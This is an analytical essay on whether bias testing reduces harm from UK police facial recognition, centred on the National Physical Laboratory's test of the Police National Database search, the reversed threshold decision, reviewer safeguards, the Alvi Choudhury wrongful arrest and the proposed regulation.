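A bias test usually measures only the system's own errors. Suppose the police run 100,000 searches for people who aren't in their database, and the software returns a wrong person in 5,000 of them. Reviewers approve 10% of these wrong candidates, or 500, and investigators arrest 4% of those, which makes 20 wrongful arrests. If a bias test leads the developer to halve the software's errors, wrongful arrests fall to 10, provided nothing else changes. But if reviewers hear that the software has improved and start approving 20% of the wrong candidates, wrongful arrests go back to 20. Repeating the bias test would show the same improvement in both cases.

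The face search on Britain's Police National Database is a useful case because much of what happened after the test is now public.

### The test of the database search

The database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces across the UK search it using pictures of unknown people, typically from security cameras, phones or doorbells. The National Physical Laboratory measured false positives in the Cognitec software that runs these searches. It used pictures of its 401 participants to run 3,914 searches of its 180,000 test photographs, each time leaving out any photographs of the person being searched for.

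At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Only 60 Black women took part, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the 0.1% for White women. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

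A false match puts someone in the database at risk, not the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.7, next to each group's share of arrests.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
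|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

The imbalance is probably smaller in real use because Black women make up a much smaller share of a real custody database than of the laboratory's evenly balanced one. But the national database is about 100 times as large, so a search at the same threshold would return many more wrong people from every group.

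Outsiders can't work out the actual rates because the threshold is secret. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose it to them.

### One month at a higher threshold

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Police chiefs learned of them that September. Their council then ordered a higher threshold, which it said greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. A month later it reversed the order, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey obtained the council's documents, which describe "a significant negative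 impact on operational effectiveness".

So the operator learned of the bias, acted on it and then reversed the fix. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told the reporters that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. But the forces' complaint is about more than convenience, because a search that fails to find a rapist also harms his past and future victims.

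To weigh the two harms, we need to know how many of the lost results were correct, and we can't tell that from the published figures. Suppose the new threshold was no stricter than 0.9, at which the software found 91.9% of the listed people in the laboratory's test. If police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's, then at most about 15% of searches (14 / 0.919) could have been for someone in the database. About 41 of every 56 searches that had returned a result would then have returned only wrong people, and the higher threshold would have lost the police very few correct results.

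But the laboratory's pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurry frame from a security camera can get a low score even when the match is right, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches. The police could have checked this by picking a few hundred of the removed results at random and seeing how those investigations turned out.

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published it that December, 21 months after the first findings. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called the late notice disappointing given its "regular engagement with the Home Office and police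 bodies". The decision to return to the more biased setting had stood for over a year before the regulator could question it.

Essex Police, by contrast, stopped using their street cameras after the Cambridge test, even though that meant losing all the alerts.

### Trained reviewers

The police argue that because people check every result, a biased search doesn't lead to biased investigations. According to the Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test, a trained operator first compares the pictures. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for evidence. The match itself counts as intelligence, not evidence, and the software makes no decisions. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the test, and the police reissued their training and guidance after it.

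This is a reasonable argument, and without any review the bias would do much more harm. But the laboratory tested only the software and excluded review by operators, so its report provides no evidence about how many mistakes reviewers catch, or whether they catch them equally well for every group.

The reviewers' task is also difficult. The software searches 19 million photographs for the faces most similar to the suspect's, so its wrong candidates tend to be lookalikes. An operator who can easily tell two random strangers apart may not be able to tell the suspect from a lookalike.

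Suppose 1,000 searches return the right person in 150 cases and only a wrong person in 410, close to the proportions in the calculation above. A reviewer approves 90% of the right candidates and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 135 right and 41 wrong, so 23% of the approved matches are wrong. A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would bring this down to 3%.

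But the second check can add much less protection than expected, because the second reviewer sees the same two pictures and knows that a trained colleague has already confirmed the match. If the second reviewer rejects only half of the remaining wrong candidates, about 14% of the approved matches are still wrong.

Review may also put far fewer people at risk without changing the ratio between groups' false positive rates. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong candidates in every group, rates of 5.5% and 0.04% become 0.55% and 0.004%. People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have less contact with, so review by mostly White officers could increase the ratio.

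The police could test their reviewers the way software is tested. They could insert candidates known to be wrong into operators' ordinary work, in random order, and record how many the operators accept for each group. This would take at least several hundred cases per group, as a software test does. The police could also randomly assign some second reviewers to work without knowing the first reviewer's decision, and see whether this helps them catch more mistakes.

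The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the software had gone into use "without adequate safeguards". It knew of no individual case of harm, but attributed this "more by luck than design".

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On January 8, 2026, five weeks after the test became public, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at his parents' home in Southampton, 100 miles away. A search of the national database had matched his custody photograph with security camera footage of the burglar. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed him and held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage was clean-shaven, had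 lighter skin and looked about ten years younger.

All the safeguards the police had described should have applied here. Thames Valley Police said the arrest followed the investigating officers' own visual assessment and was not influenced by racial profiling. If so, at least one person compared the pictures and agreed with the software. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists other warning signs. Choudhury lived far from the crime, had no convictions, and was more than four years older than in his photograph. He also offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers took him into custody.

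A single arrest can't show that the software's bias caused it, because the software makes some false matches for White people too. The force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied that it was unlawful. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

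The case also shows how one mistake can lead to another. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The new arrest added a second photograph, which the software could also match to a stranger. Deleting photographs of people the police never charged would protect them from this kind of error, whatever software the police use. William Webster, the government's biometrics commissioner, raised concerns about such photographs in December 2024.

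An officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise his case as part of "wider organisational learning", because face recognition was already under review. If forces treat complaints this way, they will struggle to learn how often such arrests happen. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. Yet in January 2026 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom they had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after a face recognition match. That search may have used different software, but the case suggests that the lack of reports is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests have occurred.

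### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. When a member of Parliament asked whether the Home Office had estimated the number of misidentifications, Jones gave no number and pointed to this inspection.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that in some cases officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". The quotation comes from CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software. The finding contradicts the claim that review protects the public every time, but it doesn't show how often review fails or whether it fails more often for some groups.

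The inspectors counted 291,341 searches of stored pictures in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Between 2018 and 2024, forces ran just over half a million searches of the national database, or roughly 75,000 a year. If the two counts cover the same kind of search, use has grown about fourfold, and the number of wrong candidates would have stayed constant only if their rate per search fell by three quarters. A bias test measures errors per search, so it doesn't reflect this growth.

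The data regulator had found similar weaknesses in audits that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that police forces complied with the rules less often when they searched stored pictures than when they used live cameras. The regulator called for better training, senior oversight and record keeping, and for checks on accuracy and bias.

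### The replacement software

The test did influence the Home Office's plans. It has bought software from Idemia to replace Cognitec's, and the laboratory found settings at which Idemia's software showed no significant variation between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement to be in use in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says that forces can start introducing it "from next year". The replacement will therefore arrive, at the earliest, almost three years after the laboratory's first findings.

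In the same announcement, the Home Office describes the new software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", although the laboratory measured gaps at stricter settings. The Home Office had planned to try the software in police work in early 2026, but the announcement includes no trial results.

Updating the software might have helped sooner. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec says its later versions have much less bias. This is only the supplier's claim, but the laboratory could have checked it by running the newer version on the pictures it already had.

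### The proposed law

On November 4, 2026, the UK government proposed a law on police use of face recognition and similar technology. The law would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog to monitor compliance. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a police force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework would also cover other public bodies.

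The police already had the test result when they lowered the threshold, so a legal duty to test would not have changed what happened in 2024. A watchdog could have made a difference, but only if someone had told it about the result. The law would therefore need to require operators to report results promptly and to publicly explain any decision to return to a setting known to be biased.

It isn't yet clear whether it will do so. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks what Parliament will put into law and what it will leave to a code of practice. He also asks who will judge whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The government intends to include the measures in its Police Reform Bill, which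 it had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote.

### Has anyone measured the harm?

There is very little evidence that bias tests reduce harm. No published study in any field appears to have compared the change in harm to people after a bias test with the change where nobody ran one.

None of the closest studies measured whether testing AI systems for bias reduces harm to people. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* measured errors on portraits, but not how those errors affected people. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that repairing the health risk score reduced bias in a dataset. Sheth and colleagues measured emergency and hospital visits, but they compared two ways of ranking patients, not clinics with and without a bias test. The Gujarat experiment found that better audits lowered pollution, but those audits checked factories against a legal limit.

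Claims about the benefits of face recognition often rest on equally weak comparisons. The Home Office reports that crime in Croydon, in south London, fell by 10.5% from the previous year while fixed face recognition cameras were on trial there. Without a comparison with a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

When the Idemia software is introduced, the Home Office could gather better evidence by choosing at random which of the 43 forces in England and Wales switch first and comparing them with those still using the old software. The forces would have to record what happened after each search, including whether officers questioned or arrested the wrong person.

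Wrongful arrests are probably too rare to be the main measure. If one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, detecting a fall by half with 80% power would take about 470,000 searches with each kind of software, or more than three years of searches at the present rate. If officers investigated or questioned the wrong person after one search in 500, detecting a fall by half would take about 23,500 searches with each, or two months of searches. The study would need to run longer than that because searches by the same force tend to have similar outcomes, and longer still to compare ethnic groups, but it would still take only months or a few years.

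### Does testing make a bad system look acceptable?

Some critics object that a bias test distracts from whether anyone should use the system at all. Privacy International (2026) argues that this question should come first, along with whether a less intrusive method would work, and that the law should ban the most harmful technologies. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. On this view, a test that leads to more accurate software might increase the harm, because greater accuracy removes the most persuasive public argument against surveillance.

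The government's announcement in November gives this objection some support. It describes the Idemia software as free of bias. It also mentions an £11 million program to triple the number of police vans with live cameras, and says the vans' software "has already been independently tested" without giving the results. A reader could easily take the existence of a test as proof that the vans are acceptable.

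Better accuracy also shifts the debate from mistakes to whether the scanning is justified. Police reported a single false alert in the Croydon trial, in which the cameras scanned almost half a million people, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police had not released the full evaluation. If the number is right, few people have reason to fear a mistake by those cameras. But the police scanned about 2,900 people for each of the 173 arrests, and measuring the error rate can't settle whether that is a fair exchange.

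These critics are right that a good test result can't justify a system on its own, but it doesn't follow that people would be better off without tests. The critics of the database search rely heavily on the laboratory's figures, and without those figures the Home Office would have had less reason to ask for an inspection or require a fairer replacement. A ban would make testing unnecessary, but the police ran the database search for a decade before the bias became public, and they would probably have kept using it if no one had tested it.

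Testers can also make their results harder to misuse. They can specify in advance a result that would mean the operator should stop using the system, and refuse to work for an operator who won't agree to it. They can report that a system met a specific limit at a specific threshold, instead of calling it fair. Someone other than the testers should then decide whether to allow the system, and should have the power to refuse. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026), a response by academics to the government's proposals, similarly argues that a commitment to independent regulation means accepting that some uses are disproportionate and that the regulator will not permit them.

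### Equal accuracy and unequal use

Another objection is that software with equal error rates can still harm one group more, because the police use it on that group more. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 residents, and the police have arrested and photographed 2,000 people from group A and 6,000 from group B. If everyone in the photo database has the same 0.1% chance per year of becoming a suspect because of a false match, then on average two innocent people in group A and six in group B will become suspects each year.

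The National Physical Laboratory's own calculations support part of this objection. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates when the laboratory assumed that police searched equally often for every group, but 9% when it assumed searches in proportion to arrests. White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias.

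Unequal numbers of searches may not by themselves show unfair treatment, since police could say they search for whoever appears in the footage of a crime. But that doesn't explain who is in the database. Choudhury was in it because of an arrest that should never have happened. If police wrongly arrest people from one group more often, that group will also face more false matches, even if the software is unbiased.

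Error rates are still worth measuring, but this is a reason to report other figures with them. Halving the chance of a false match in the example would spare one person in group A and three in group B, so the group that the police photograph most would benefit most. Testers could combine the error rates with police records to estimate how many innocent people per 100,000 residents of each group become suspects in a year. That estimate would reflect changes in the software, the threshold, the number of searches or the rules for deleting photographs.
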